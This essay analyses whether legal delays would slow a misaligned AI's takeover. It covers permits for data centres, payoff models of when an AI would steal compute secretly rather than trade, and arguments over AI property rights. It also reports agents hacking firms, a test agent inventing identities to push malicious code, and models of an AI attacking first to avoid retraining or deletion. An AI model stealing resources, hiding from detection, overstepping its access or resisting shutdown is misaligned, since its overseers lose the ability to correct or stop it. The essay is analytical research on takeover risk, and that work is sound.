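# Whether a Misaligned AI Would Need Legal Legitimacy to Take Over

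## What does it mean for an AI to need legal legitimacy?

In an AI takeover, one or more AIs would gain control that humans could no longer reverse. People who take the possibility seriously disagree about how much the law would slow it down. A company cannot do much without registrations, bank accounts, building permits and a connection to the power grid, and the offices that grant these work at human speed. Some writers expect the same offices to hold back an AI that sought control against human wishes. Others reply that such an AI could steal, hack or threaten instead of waiting for approval.

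An AI that wanted a data centre, a building full of the computers that AI systems run on, could have a company buy or build one. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) reports that the shell takes 18 to 24 months in most American markets, and that the average wait for power is four years. The International Energy Agency finds that queues for a grid connection average seven to ten years in Europe's main data-centre hubs. The biggest projects can move faster. The research institute Epoch AI tracks them through satellite images and permits, and *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (GlobeSt, 2026) reports that Epoch's timelines from construction to operation range from just over a year to about 3.6 years. Some developers avoid the grid queue by burning gas on site, according to the trade publication Capacity, and this is lawful.

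The AI could instead persuade an owner to lend or rent it existing servers. It would then have to wait for a person to agree, and often for an account approval and an identity check. Those checks were an obstacle not long ago. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that models could not reliably pass the ones required to rent servers over the internet, known as cloud computing.

The AI could also secretly use somebody else's machines, which would require nobody's approval. It would wait until it found a weakness in the owner's security, then keep the servers for as long as nobody noticed. AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) have already broken into outside firms' computers. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic may face formal EU investigations over agents that hacked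 Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and three other firms. Holding on to a building's worth of servers for months would be harder than breaking in.

Legal delay is time spent waiting for a registration, licence, permit, account approval or court decision. The extralegal route means getting resources or compliance through theft, fraud, hacking or threats. Only part of the four-year wait for power is legal delay. Capacity also mentions strained supplies of gas turbines, transformers and advanced chips, which would slow anyone constructing a new building illegally too.

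### Why an AI would want the servers

A misaligned AI pursues goals its makers and users do not want. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, collects several definitions of misalignment, some about an AI's goals and others about its behaviour, and finds that all of them involve something unintended or undesirable from a human point of view. The misalignment can be slight, as in Thorstad's example of a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea.

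Misalignment can also arise without malice. Developers train a model with rewards that are often only a stand-in for what they want. Even when the reward is sensible, the model can learn the wrong lesson from it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin, which was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

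An AI takeover need not involve violence, or even a crime. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts it as loss of control both when people passively cede control and when AI systems undermine it in pursuit of their own goals. A takeover is a loss of control that humans cannot reverse. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some think that outcomes as bad as human extinction are plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch it in time.

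The usual explanation for why an AI with odd goals would want a building full of servers is instrumental convergence, a thesis that the philosopher Nick Bostrom put forward in 2012. Survival, resources and better technology help with almost any goal, so intelligent agents with very different goals are likely to pursue them. For example, an AI that wants coins and an AI that wants people to drink tea can both use more computing power.

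Thorstad accepts that power is useful but argues that an agent that would benefit from power may still not seek it, let alone seek it to the point of disempowering humanity. Money would help him with many things, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. This is a good objection to the view that takeover attempts are inevitable. It has less force on the question of whether legal requirements would slow a takeover, because there we assume that the AI already seeks control. The objection still applies in part, since an AI might want control but be unwilling to commit particular crimes, and a permit office would be a bigger obstacle to that AI than to one with no scruples.

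### Legality, standing and acceptance

The word "legitimacy" can refer to three separate things. The first is whether an act is legal. The second is whether the actor has legal standing, meaning the capacity, recognised by courts, to own property, make contracts and sue. (Lawyers often use "standing" more narrowly, for the right to bring a particular case.) The third is perceived legitimacy, which is the belief of officials, staff and the public that an actor is entitled to do what it does.

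The sociologist Max Weber treated legitimacy as belief of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), Weber considered a regime legitimate when the people under it have faith in it, whether because of tradition, the charisma of its rulers, or trust in the legality of the order. Many philosophers instead use the word for power that is actually justified, and call a government that merely gets people to obey a de facto authority. Whether an AI's power would be justified matters a great deal morally, but it has little bearing on how fast the AI could get that power, because a clerk who believes a forged order is real will carry it out as promptly as a real one.

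An AI agent can act legally without having legal standing. When it orders printer paper for a customer who asked for it, the order is legal, but the contract is the customer's. A company that commits fraud breaks the law but keeps its legal standing, so it still owns its offices and can go to court. This difference matters in the hacking cases because an agent that broke into Hugging Face has no money to pay a fine, and the companies would pay the penalties that Stanciuc mentions, up to 3% of yearly sales. *Law-Following AI*, a proposal for designing agents that obey human laws, refers to actions "that would be illegal if performed by humans", which leaves open whether the law applies to the agent itself.

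An actor can have legal standing and act lawfully but still lack public acceptance. The companies behind Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion programme of American data centres, can sign contracts and apply for permits like any other company. But Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports a ban on future data centres in Lordstown, where Stargate has a site, and local opposition to a site in Michigan.

An impostor is accepted as legitimate but has no legal basis or standing. In July 2026, an agent being tested at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sought this kind of acceptance. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how the agent invented several online identities and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to approve malicious code. The maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately given the agent internet access and switched off some safety filters, so the episode is poor evidence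 of how often such things happen. It does show that an AI can seek perceived legitimacy without legal standing or a legal basis for its actions.

An AI that lacks legal standing can also use borrowed standing by acting through a person or company that has it, with or without their knowledge. Lawful cover is slightly different. It is an appearance of ordinary legal activity that gives no one a reason to investigate. A front company with tidy accounts would provide both. A forged invoice that looks like all the others provides some cover but no standing.

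### Two meanings of "need"

The claim that an AI needs legal legitimacy can mean that a takeover is impossible without it, or only that a takeover without it would be slower or riskier. People can easily argue for the weaker claim and then draw conclusions that depend on the stronger one. The stronger claim requires some necessary step that theft, fraud, hacking and threats cannot accomplish, however slowly the AI proceeds. A single workable extralegal route is enough to refute it.

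Delays to data centres are a good example of the weaker claim. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay costs an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, or more than 5 percent of its total value. That is a large loss, but a developer can absorb it and carry on.

A delay is binding if it lengthens the whole plan, which depends on where it falls in the plan and whether there is a faster route around it. The World Economic Forum (2026) reports that grid connections can take 4 to 10 years, while companies typically plan and build data centres within two to three. For a developer who must use the grid, the connection is binding, and a quicker building permit would not help. If the developer can get gas turbines for the site, the connection may no longer be binding. An AI that uses servers somebody else has already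 connected to power does not face this delay.

An AI would have to weigh the time saved against exposure risk, the chance per month that an operation is discovered and stopped, which adds up over time. In a made-up example, stolen servers carry an exposure risk of 5% a month and an outwardly lawful purchase carries 0.5%, but the purchase takes four years to complete while the theft takes no time.

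| How long the AI needs the servers | Chance that theft stays undiscovered | Chance that purchase stays undiscovered |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.95³ ≈ 86% | 0.995⁵¹ ≈ 77% |
| 48 months | 0.95⁴⁸ ≈ 9% | 0.995⁹⁶ ≈ 62% |

The exponents are larger for the purchase because the plan must also stay undiscovered during the four years of waiting. On these numbers, the AI does better by stealing for a short project and buying for a long one, so it "needs" lawful cover, in the weaker sense, only for the long one. The real rates are unknown. The calculation also assumes that one discovery ends the plan, which would be wrong for an AI that can move to another owner's machines.

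Discovery matters less if it has few consequences. A credible sanction is a punishment that humans are able to impose and would find worth imposing. A fine would not deter an AI that owns nothing, but the threat of switching off its servers might, as long as humans can still do that.

### The dispute

One side holds that the time institutions take to process things limits how much an AI gains from thinking fast. This view draws on *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about beneficial AI by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. Amodei imagines millions of copies of a very capable model working at 10 to 100 times human speed, and asks what would still slow them down. He compares the situation to an air force that has run out of planes and gains little from more pilots. The limits he lists include the speed of the outside world, missing data, physical laws, and "constraints from humans"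 such as legal requirements and the behaviour of governments. *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a reply on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, considers the institutional and legal constraints "more binding" than Amodei does and therefore expects slower progress.

If a plan takes ten months of thinking and forty months of waiting, thinking a hundred times faster only shortens it from fifty months to just over forty. This holds even for a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, provided that it has to wait.

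The other side replies that an AI willing to break the law would not wait for permits, so the forty months would not apply to it. Amodei's text leaves room for this reply. He says that an aligned AI, one that wants what its makers and users want, would not wish to break laws or harm people, and he treats unaligned AI separately, as a question of risk. He also expects intelligence to find ways around many human constraints over time, within ethical limits. An AI without those limits would have more options. To conclude from his list that permits would slow a misaligned AI, one must also explain why that AI would bother with permits.

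A thief can take only what somebody has already built, and has to spend time and effort hiding. The AI might also gain more by trading than by stealing. These are reasons crime may be the worse choice in a given case, but they do not restore the general cap.

Most real plans would probably mix legal and illegal steps. An AI might steal money and use it to rent servers through a registered company, or run an honest business for years and commit one crime at the end. To assess a mixed plan, one has to check whether each step requires waiting for an approval and, if so, whether something faster could replace it.

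Evidence could settle parts of this. Records of how long intrusions and frauds go undetected would replace the made-up rates in the table. A survey of approvals could establish which have a quick substitute, lawful or not. Experiments can also test what AI systems do when the permitted route is blocked. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models a set of workplace computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually forbade. The models took the shortcut in 5.1% of 1,680 runs. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points compared with matching runs in which it stayed open. The stakes were low and two models produced about two thirds of the cases, so the figures do not show what a superintelligence would do, but they measure the disposition that the two sides are arguing about.

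## When would an AI that could steal prefer to trade?

An AI that wants control might still gain more by obeying the law than by breaking it. It would then wait for permits like any other developer, so legal delays would slow it down even if it had no scruples. Several economists and AI researchers think selfish AIs would usually have this incentive to obey the law.

### The case for lawful selfishness

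The economist Robin Hanson made an early version of the argument in 2009. In his view, as described in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026), a law all parties accept matters most, and humans could then live on retirement income from what they own. Hanson likens this to picking a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills left to sell, so they care a lot about whether the locals will rob them and much less about whether the locals share their values. In a follow-up, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he points out that people already live at peace with foreigners quite unlike themselves through trade, contracts, law and treaties, which depend on commitments and on monitoring important acts.

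Matthew Barnett, of the AI start-up Mechanize, argues that a misaligned AI could do better by trading than by taking over. An AI that wants paperclips can get a job and spend its wages on them, and if it is far more capable than people, it will earn far more than they do. A revolt uses up resources and may fail, and each ally the plotters recruit makes them easier to discover. Barnett accepts that a very powerful AI might win easily. But he thinks that weak humans would also have little worth taking, just as a billionaire has little reason to rob someone on the minimum wage. He and others conclude that legal rights would give AIs more to lose. *Consider granting AIs freedom* and *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) both develop the proposal to grant such rights.

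The comparison with a poor worker is partly misleading, because someone on the minimum wage owns very little, while humans together own nearly all the land, power stations and chips, so robbing them would be worth a great deal. Humans are also a threat to an AI as long as they can switch it off or train a rival with different goals. And Barnett mostly compares honest work with open revolt. An AI that kept its job and stole secretly would take less risk than one that revolted, and it would still earn its wages.

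In an essay on the conditions under which AIs would seek power, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes an AI comparing its best plan for seizing power with its best alternative. Four attitudes matter: how content it is with the alternative, how much it wants the power, how much it dislikes the acts needed to get it, and how much it dislikes trying and failing. Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She would have an even chance of getting $10 million, but would then have to live abroad under a false name. She might refuse because she likes her job, doesn't want the money on those terms, objects to lying and stealing, or fears getting caught.

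So an AI, like Thorstad with his bank, could want to be in charge and still reject every available way of taking over. Carlsmith adds that these reasons for restraint can fail if takeover is very easy and there are many ways to do it. The AI would then have little need to worry about failure and could probably find a route that avoids the acts it objects to, so even a mild preference for being in charge would be enough to motivate takeover. He considers it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligence would be in this position, but far from certain, since somewhat weaker AIs would already exist and could help to restrain it.

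Law can directly affect two of these attitudes, by making honest work more rewarding and failure more painful. It doesn't affect the AI's dislike of particular acts unless the AI objects to breaking the law as such.

### When humans can punish theft

Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, turns the argument into a series of small games in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025). He imagines a superintelligence that wants to make paperclips and gives no weight to human welfare. It needs zinc, which humans own. The AI moves first and either trades for the zinc or steals it. If it steals, humans can do nothing, or they can take the zinc back and punish the AI by fining it, limiting its electricity and computing power, or cutting off its internet access.

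The AI most prefers unpunished theft, because it gets the zinc without paying. Trade comes second and punished theft last. Thompson predicts the AI's choice by working backwards from the humans' decision about whether to punish it. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that humans would lose 50 by tolerating the theft and 30 by recovering the zinc and punishing the AI. They would punish it, and the AI can foresee this, so it trades. If they would lose 80 by punishing it, they would let the theft go, so the AI steals. The AI's goals are the same in both cases. Under Thompson's rule, it trades only if humans would lose less by punishing the theft than by tolerating it.

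This explains why a sanction is credible only if imposing it is both possible and worthwhile. A government may be able to switch off a whole region's data centres, but it will not do so over a small theft. An AI could exploit this by taking a little from each of many owners. It could also make punishing it more disruptive, for example by running systems that hospitals and banks depend on. But Thompson's game contains only one theft. Real governments often spend more on prosecuting a thief than the goods were worth, because they want to discourage future thefts. A government that thinks ahead like this would punish more often than the game predicts.

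Thompson also assumes that humans notice every theft. The following extension, which is not in his paper, drops that assumption. Say that trade is worth 60 to the AI, that undiscovered theft is worth 100, and that theft followed by punishment costs it 200, since it loses the zinc as well. If q is the chance that humans discover and punish the theft, then stealing is worth on average

100(1 − q) − 200q = 100 − 300q.

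Trade is better when this is less than 60, so when q is above 40/300, or about 13%. A fairly modest chance of detection is therefore enough to make this AI prefer trade to theft, but the result is sensitive to the other assumptions.

| Change to the example | Chance of detection above which the AI trades |
|---|---|
| None | 13% |
| Humans punish only half of the thefts they detect | 27% |
| Humans can take the zinc back but cannot punish the AI further | 40% |
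| Trade takes four years to pay off, and the AI values each later year 10% less | 20% |

The last row shows the effect of legal delay. Waiting lowers the value of the lawful route, here from 60 to 39, so a slow permit office gives the AI a stronger reason to steal. With the 5% monthly exposure risk from the earlier server example, the total chance of discovery passes 13% in the third month, so with these payoffs theft would be the better choice only for projects of up to two months.

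### When humans cannot punish it

Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong for any government to punish. In one version, equally strong rival AIs control neighbouring areas, and people can move part of their zinc production to a rival. The AI can take everything at once, or it can take less each period and leave people enough to make staying worthwhile, which Thompson calls skimming. If it ever takes everything, people move production away for good.

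Let S be what the AI gets in the period when it takes everything, T what it gets in each period of skimming, and s what it can still take in each period after people have moved. The AI's patience is a discount factor d between 0 and 1, which means that a unit of zinc next period is worth d units today. Skimming for ever is worth T + dT + d²T and so on, which adds up to T/(1 − d). Taking everything is worth S now and s in every later period, or S + ds/(1 − d). The AI prefers to skim, or is at least indifferent, when

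T/(1 − d) ≥ S + ds/(1 − d).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d and rearranging gives Thompson's condition:

d(S − s) ≥ S − T.

An AI that could take everything does at least as well by skimming if d(S − s) ≥ S − T. Here S is what it gets by taking everything now, T is what it gets each period by skimming, s is what it can take in each later period after total theft, and d is its discount factor, which is higher for a more patient AI. The right-hand side is the extra immediate gain from taking everything. The left-hand side is larger when the AI is more patient and when total theft does more damage to what it can take later. If S = 100, T = 40 and s = 10, d must be at least about 0.67. With d = 0.9, skimming is worth 400 in total and taking everything is worth 190. With d = 0.5, the totals are 80 and 110, so the AI takes everything.

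In the next version, a single dominant AI has no rivals, and people have nowhere else to go. The AI can still do better by taxing people than by ruining them, because people who expect to lose everything stop producing. The economist Mancur Olson used this argument to explain why a settled dictator may treat his subjects better than a passing bandit does. The condition is the same as before, except that s is now small because people have stopped producing, and T is a tax.

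Both results require that humans produce more for the AI when it leaves them alone than the AI could get by replacing them. Thompson defends this assumption with comparative advantage, arguing that even an AI that is better at mining zinc might prefer to use its computing power on harder problems and leave the mining to people. But Mohseni reports that Noah Smith, an economics writer who uses a similar argument to predict that humans will keep well-paid jobs, allows an important exception. If energy can be turned into more computing power, the AI might gain more by starving humans and building more AI. In the numerical example, suppose the AI could run the mines itself and get 50 per period after taking everything. The condition would then require d to be at least 1.2, which is impossible, so the AI would take everything however patient it was.

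The risk of being displaced by a newer model can also make an AI less patient. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient because it has backups and no natural lifespan, but these don't ensure that it keeps its position. If a newer model has a 40% chance of displacing it each period, it should value next period's zinc at no more than 0.6 of today's, which is below the 0.67 it would need to hold back.

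In a different model, patience makes conflict more attractive. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that earns a fixed reward each period until humans shut it down, with a 1% chance of shutdown per period. The AI can instead seize control immediately, which ends the risk of shutdown but causes a one-time loss of reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, cooperating is worth about 50 periods of reward, while seizing control is worth 99 minus the loss. The AI therefore seizes control unless the loss exceeds about 49 periods of reward.

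Saklakov assumes that every attempt succeeds. If a failed attempt ended in shutdown, the AI would want at least a 51% chance of success even if the attempt had no other downside, so the risk of failure can deter a patient AI too. The two models still reach opposite conclusions because in one the AI lives off human production, which a patient AI wants to preserve, and in the other humans might switch the AI off, so a patient AI wants to take away their ability to do that. An AI planning a takeover today would probably be in both situations.

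Thompson's strong AI never trades, whether it has rivals or not. In his model, trade yields less than even the reduced takings s, because the AI can always take something for free. Its restraint consists of stealing less, which might make an enormous difference to the people it steals from but has nothing to do with lawfulness. An AI that skims does not sign contracts or apply for permits, so legal delay would not slow it down. Where a dominant AI rules people who cannot punish it or leave, the takeover has already happened, so Thompson's result there is about how the AI would treat people afterwards.

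Trade returns in his last version, in which the AI can deal with a group of humans only once and has no interest in their future. It would take any surplus they produced, so they produce only enough for themselves. With no mined zinc to steal, the AI can either ignore the humans or pay them in advance and collect the zinc later. It pays if the value of the trade, discounted for the wait, is at least what it would get by ignoring them. For example, if the trade is worth 60 and ignoring them is worth 30, the discount factor must be at least 0.5.

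This result is clever because the AI trades with people who have no power to punish it, but it applies less widely than it appears to. It protects only things that do not exist yet. An AI that wants a finished data centre can take it, because the owners can no longer threaten to leave it unbuilt. The model also treats humans as a single player, whereas in practice some mine owner might produce a surplus despite the risk of theft. Finally, the AI in the model can only trade with people, steal from them or ignore them. It cannot threaten them until they go back to work, although a real AI could easily think of trying this.

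### Whose property would AIs respect?

Another argument for lawful behaviour applies even if humans are weak and useless. If there are many AIs, they will want property rules to deal with one another, and an AI that robbed humans would weaken those rules for everybody. Guive Assadi illustrates this in *The case for AI property rights* with Alaska, whose non-federal wealth he puts at roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take that wealth, and they would easily win any civil war that followed. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that nobody would feel their property was safe afterwards, so people would stop working and investing, and there would be little left worth buying.

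In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the argument that AIs would respect human property because they need the rule of law among themselves. They doubt that there will be many AIs of similar strength, since one might get far ahead or several might merge. Even if there are many, they could respect each other's property and not ours. When a farmer takes a hen's eggs, his neighbours do not conclude that he will rob them next. AIs might also be able to trust each other in ways that humans could not, for instance by inspecting one another's minds or jointly building another AI to represent them.

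Yudkowsky and Soares also ask the reader to imagine a city whose law gives most of the property to ordinary mice. The mice make the big decisions by running over a board with the options written on it, and the human residents have to obey. It is hard to predict when or how this arrangement would end, but easy to predict that the humans would end up with the power. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise expect AIs to end up with the power in any world that AIs run but humans legally own.

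*On owning galaxies* makes a related case against investors who hope their AI shares will one day buy them planets. It argues that property always depends on somebody's power to defend it, and that the Aztecs' legal claim to their gold did not stop the Spanish. AIs might recognise each other's property, as countries recognise each other's borders, and leave humans out of the agreement. The essay also complicates the lawful-AI argument by suggesting that a superintelligence could respect every contract, steal nothing, and still persuade humans to sign away everything they own.

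In a reply below the essay, the writer Scott Alexander defends the idea that money could keep its value if AIs follow their developers' instructions. If AI is misaligned, he says, "obviously nobody gets anything". His defence therefore gives no reason to expect a misaligned AI to respect property.

The AI researcher Katja Grace offers a better answer to Yudkowsky and Soares. She was sceptical of Hanson's view at first, but partly changed her mind after thinking about how law works. Without law, the strongest coalition can rob everyone else until a stronger one forms. Law is in effect a promise by a very large group to side with the victim whenever someone attacks. Anyone who wants to break that promise has to win over members who hold most of the group's power before somebody reports the plot. The people they approach have a reason to refuse, because a majority that has plundered one minority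 may later plunder another that includes them.

On Grace's account, humans could be quite weak and still be safe, even if AIs aren't kind, as long as power is spread among enough strong parties that none of them can easily assemble a majority. If three AIs had as much power as everyone else combined, they could reach an agreement far more easily than millions of agents could.

Grace acknowledges a weakness in her argument. Joining in a robbery is less frightening when everyone can see where it will stop. If AIs took all human property and no AI property, each AI could be fairly confident that it would not be next. The hen example works because no farmer worries about being treated as a hen. Grace therefore hopes for many kinds of robots and robot-human mixtures, so that there is no obvious line between robots and people. Hanson recommends that humans and AIs live intermingled and settle all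 their disputes through the same institutions.

Assadi also accepts that his case fails if one AI dominates or if AIs coordinate perfectly, but he doubts that they will. Neural networks are hard to understand even for the AIs that run on them, so looking into another AI's mind may reveal little, and one party could hide a back door in a jointly built AI. He also argues that large differences in sophistication do not usually lead to robbery. Amazon, for example, does not seize the stock of a man selling ice cream on the beach. He borrows Grace's point that ants could do useful jobs for humans, such as cleaning pipes, but we do not trade with them because we have no way to ask. Humans and AIs can talk, so the mice are a poor comparison in at least one way.

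The historical evidence is less comforting. Assadi discusses the American government's removal of the Cherokees from their land in the 1830s, which broke its treaties with them. He thinks this mistake hurt the government because other tribes then had less reason to trust its offers. But the settlers' own property system survived. A powerful group can evidently rob outsiders and still keep its internal rules, as Yudkowsky and Soares say. Whether humans would be outsiders to AIs remains an open question. An AI whose wealth depends on the same registries, courts and banks as ours would harm itself by wrecking them. Once AIs have built separate institutions, they no longer have this reason to preserve ours.

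Grace's argument also does not cover secret theft, and this gap matters more for a takeover than for the distant future. People and AIs will fear being robbed next only if they see the robbery. If an AI secretly uses someone else's servers and nobody finds out, confidence in property rights is unaffected, and the majority Grace describes cannot side with a victim it does not know about. Her mechanism would deter an AI from confiscating human property openly, but not from a theft it expects to keep hidden.

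### When sanctions stop being credible

An AI that obeys the law only because it fears punishment has no reason to keep obeying once the threat of punishment is no longer credible. This can happen without any change in its goals, for example if it becomes stronger or copies itself somewhere humans cannot reach. Until then it would behave much like an AI that respects the law for its own sake, so a clean record would be weak evidence about what it will do later.

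Mohseni models humans and an AI dividing a fixed stock of resources, where each side may be able to hurt the other if they cannot agree. He asks when a deal could leave humans better off than they were before AI, even if the AI does not care about them at all. Once the AI no longer needs anything humans supply, such a deal exists only if the share of resources humans need is smaller than the fraction of the AI's output they could destroy.

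A made-up example shows how whether a deal is possible can change over time. Suppose that AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands. In the formula Mohseni uses for his calculations, people can then live as well as before on a tenth of them. If humans could destroy a fifth of the AI's output, a deal is possible, because the AI would give up more than the tenth that humans need to avoid that loss. Now suppose that the AI's output grows twentyfold while the damage humans can do stays the same. Humans can then destroy only 1% of it, and the AI would not concede a tenth of the resources to prevent that. The deal could still survive if humans shared in the growth, so that resources in their hands became more than a hundred times as productive as they were without AI.

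Mohseni assumes, without proving it, that human leverage shrinks as AI becomes more capable. This is plausible for the usual penalties. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that economic sanctions, legal liability and even physical force may lose their effect on a rogue AI that can replicate and secure its own computing power or energy. For example, switching off a data centre is only a minor punishment for an AI that has copies in several other countries.

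This makes some thefts more tempting than the detection example suggests. An AI that would never steal zinc might still steal enough servers to keep a hidden copy running, because that would reduce the punishment for every later theft. In the example, trade was better once the chance of detection passed 13%. That threshold rises to 40% if humans can only take the goods back, and if they cannot even do that, trade is never better, however likely detection is.

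Humans may foresee that nothing will force an AI to keep its promises once it is stronger, which gives them a reason to restrict it or shut it down early. Saklakov concludes that there is no stable peace if both sides know that the AI would lose nothing by attacking. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that humans and AIs are especially likely to face such commitment problems and, because AI capabilities are hard to measure, to misjudge each other's strength. An AI might wrongly believe that humans can't punish it and attack while they can still stop it, or humans might rely on a penalty that no longer works.

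Legal requirements slow a takeover only while humans can credibly threaten to punish the AI for ignoring them. During that time, an AI that wants a data centre has to go through the same approvals as anyone else, though it can earn money and improve its abilities while it waits. Once the threat is gone, it has no reason to finish the process. A four-year wait for a grid connection, for example, would delay it by the full four years only if the threat lasted that long.

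## Can an AI use the law when it has no legal standing?

Under present law an AI is property, so even one that preferred trade to theft could not own anything, sign a contract, sue or apply for a building permit in its own name. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, point out that the company that owns an AI may copy, alter, restrict or delete it, and that the police and courts will support the company if anyone interferes. They add that a customer who promises the AI payment can accept its work and then refuse to pay, and that if the customer does pay, the owner can take the money.

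Programs form contracts every day. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, two programs can conclude a valid contract without any human looking at it. But the parties to such a contract are the people or companies using the programs. An AI that wants to use the law for its own ends must therefore either act through somebody who already has legal standing or wait for the law to change.

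### How rights might prevent a fight

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, published in the Virginia Law Review, Salib and Goldstein argue that the law should change because it pushes some AIs and their owners into conflict. They consider AIs of roughly human ability that plan ahead and have goals partly at odds with ours. An AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less to the owner than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%, so the owner will want to retrain or delete it. The AI can foresee this, which gives it a reason to strike first. Threats of punishment do little to deter it, because it already expects to be switched off.

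They model the conflict as a game in which higher numbers are better:

| | Humans attack | Humans hold back |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI holds back | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Whatever the humans do, the AI gets more by attacking. If they attack, it gets 1,000 instead of 0, and if they don't, it gets 5,000 instead of 3,000. The humans face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have had 3,000 each if neither attacked. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. "Attack" is meant broadly here, so a software company that retires an old model is attacking it, since the model can no longer pursue its goals.

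Salib and Goldstein consider one possible remedy, giving AIs a right not to be deleted, too fragile. Humans would still put the AI to work for their own purposes, only less harshly. The AI will accept this arrangement only if it gets more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting, and humans will choose it over leaving the AI alone only if they keep more than 3,000. With 5,000 to divide, a split of 1,500 for the AI and 3,500 for humans satisfies both. If the AI could instead get 3,999 from a one-sided attack, no split would satisfy both. Humans might also withdraw the right once it became burdensome, and the AI would expect them to.

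Contracts work better in the model because each exchange benefits both sides. Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, hold property and sue people who injure them. A contract never to attack would be worthless, since the courts might not survive an attack to enforce it. But a court can enforce a series of small bargains, such as a vaccine design in return for computing time. Each exchange is worth 3 to each side, and an attack ends the series. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained by a successful surprise attack. Peaceful trade is then stable because neither side would do better by attacking a partner that keeps trading.

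This calculation ignores impatience. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally mean only that more exchanges are needed, but this holds only up to a point. With a discount factor d, as in Thompson's model, an endless series of exchanges is worth 3/(1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. With one exchange a day, the AI could discount the future by about 20% a year and still prefer trade, but with one a month, it could discount by less than 1% a year. The numbers are only illustrative, as Salib and Goldstein stress. Still, an AI that expects a newer model to displace it soon might prefer to attack no matter how long trade could continue.

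Mutual attack also remains stable, because an AI that expects an attack gets 0 by trading and 1,000 by fighting. If the whole series of exchanges is worth 6,000 to the AI, it should trade only when it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that humans will trade too. If the series is worth 10,000, a 17% chance is enough. Peace therefore requires less trust when trade is more valuable, but it still requires some.

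War destroys resources, which gives both sides a separate reason to make a deal. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side expects half of the remaining 80%, or 40%. Both would prefer any peaceful split that gives them more than that, which leaves 20% to bargain over. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 90%, it would expect 72% and humans would expect 8%. The two sides would still have 20% to bargain over, but humans might have to accept little more than 8%.

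### Where the argument for rights fails

In a section called "Is Law Irrelevant?", Salib and Goldstein discuss the objection that, with so much at stake, humans and AIs might not care about the law. Realist scholars of international relations hold that states obey international law only when it suits them. The legal scholar Robert Ellickson argued that neighbours in close-knit communities settle most disputes through informal norms. If humans and AIs behaved similarly, they would trade or fight for more basic reasons, and statutes would make no difference.

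Salib and Goldstein reply that "humanity" consists of many people who follow the law. A judge will not enforce an AI's contract just because it would be wise, and a company will not give an obsolete model a bank account unless it has to. Even if the law could not change what either side stands to gain, granting rights early would show AIs that humans intend to trade, which matters when each side wants to trade only if the other does.

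The reply is convincing about humans but less so about AIs. In the model, an AI can either trade or launch an all-out attack, but it can't trade openly while stealing in secret.

Salib and Goldstein expect rights to help only with moderately powerful AIs. Humans can reliably control a low-power AI, so giving it rights changes little. A high-power AI could defeat humanity while losing almost nothing and would gain nothing from trade, so rights would not restrain it. "We are dead either way," they write. A moderate-power AI might win or lose a war, and it still benefits from dealing with people.

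Salib and Goldstein think the middle range is wide and could even include some superintelligences, if people still have something to sell. An AI that is short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers, because people don't need advanced chips to live. Like Noah Smith, they make an exception for an AI that is short of energy. They concede that their argument fails once human work has no value to AIs.

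The most worrying objection is that rights would help an AI gather the means of takeover. It could earn money lawfully, buy computing power, weapons and political influence, and attack once it was strong enough. Salib and Goldstein accept that this could happen if a moderate-power AI used its rights to become a high-power one. But they argue that without rights, a moderate-power AI would try to take over anyway, so at worst, rights would postpone the war and make it harder for humans to win.

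To reduce that danger, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. AIs could not invest in weapons or influence, or improve their own abilities without human oversight, and they might have to keep records of how they used computing power. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the AI become ungovernable, even if the violation had not yet harmed anyone. AIs would also have no general right to privacy or to copy themselves.

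Their reply depends on war being nearly certain without rights. Carlsmith's reasons for restraint cast doubt on this, since an AI might object to the acts a takeover requires or fear that it would fail. If many moderate-power AIs would never have attacked, giving them property would make them stronger while preventing few wars. An AI could also easily avoid the duties if it could do business through a company it secretly controlled.

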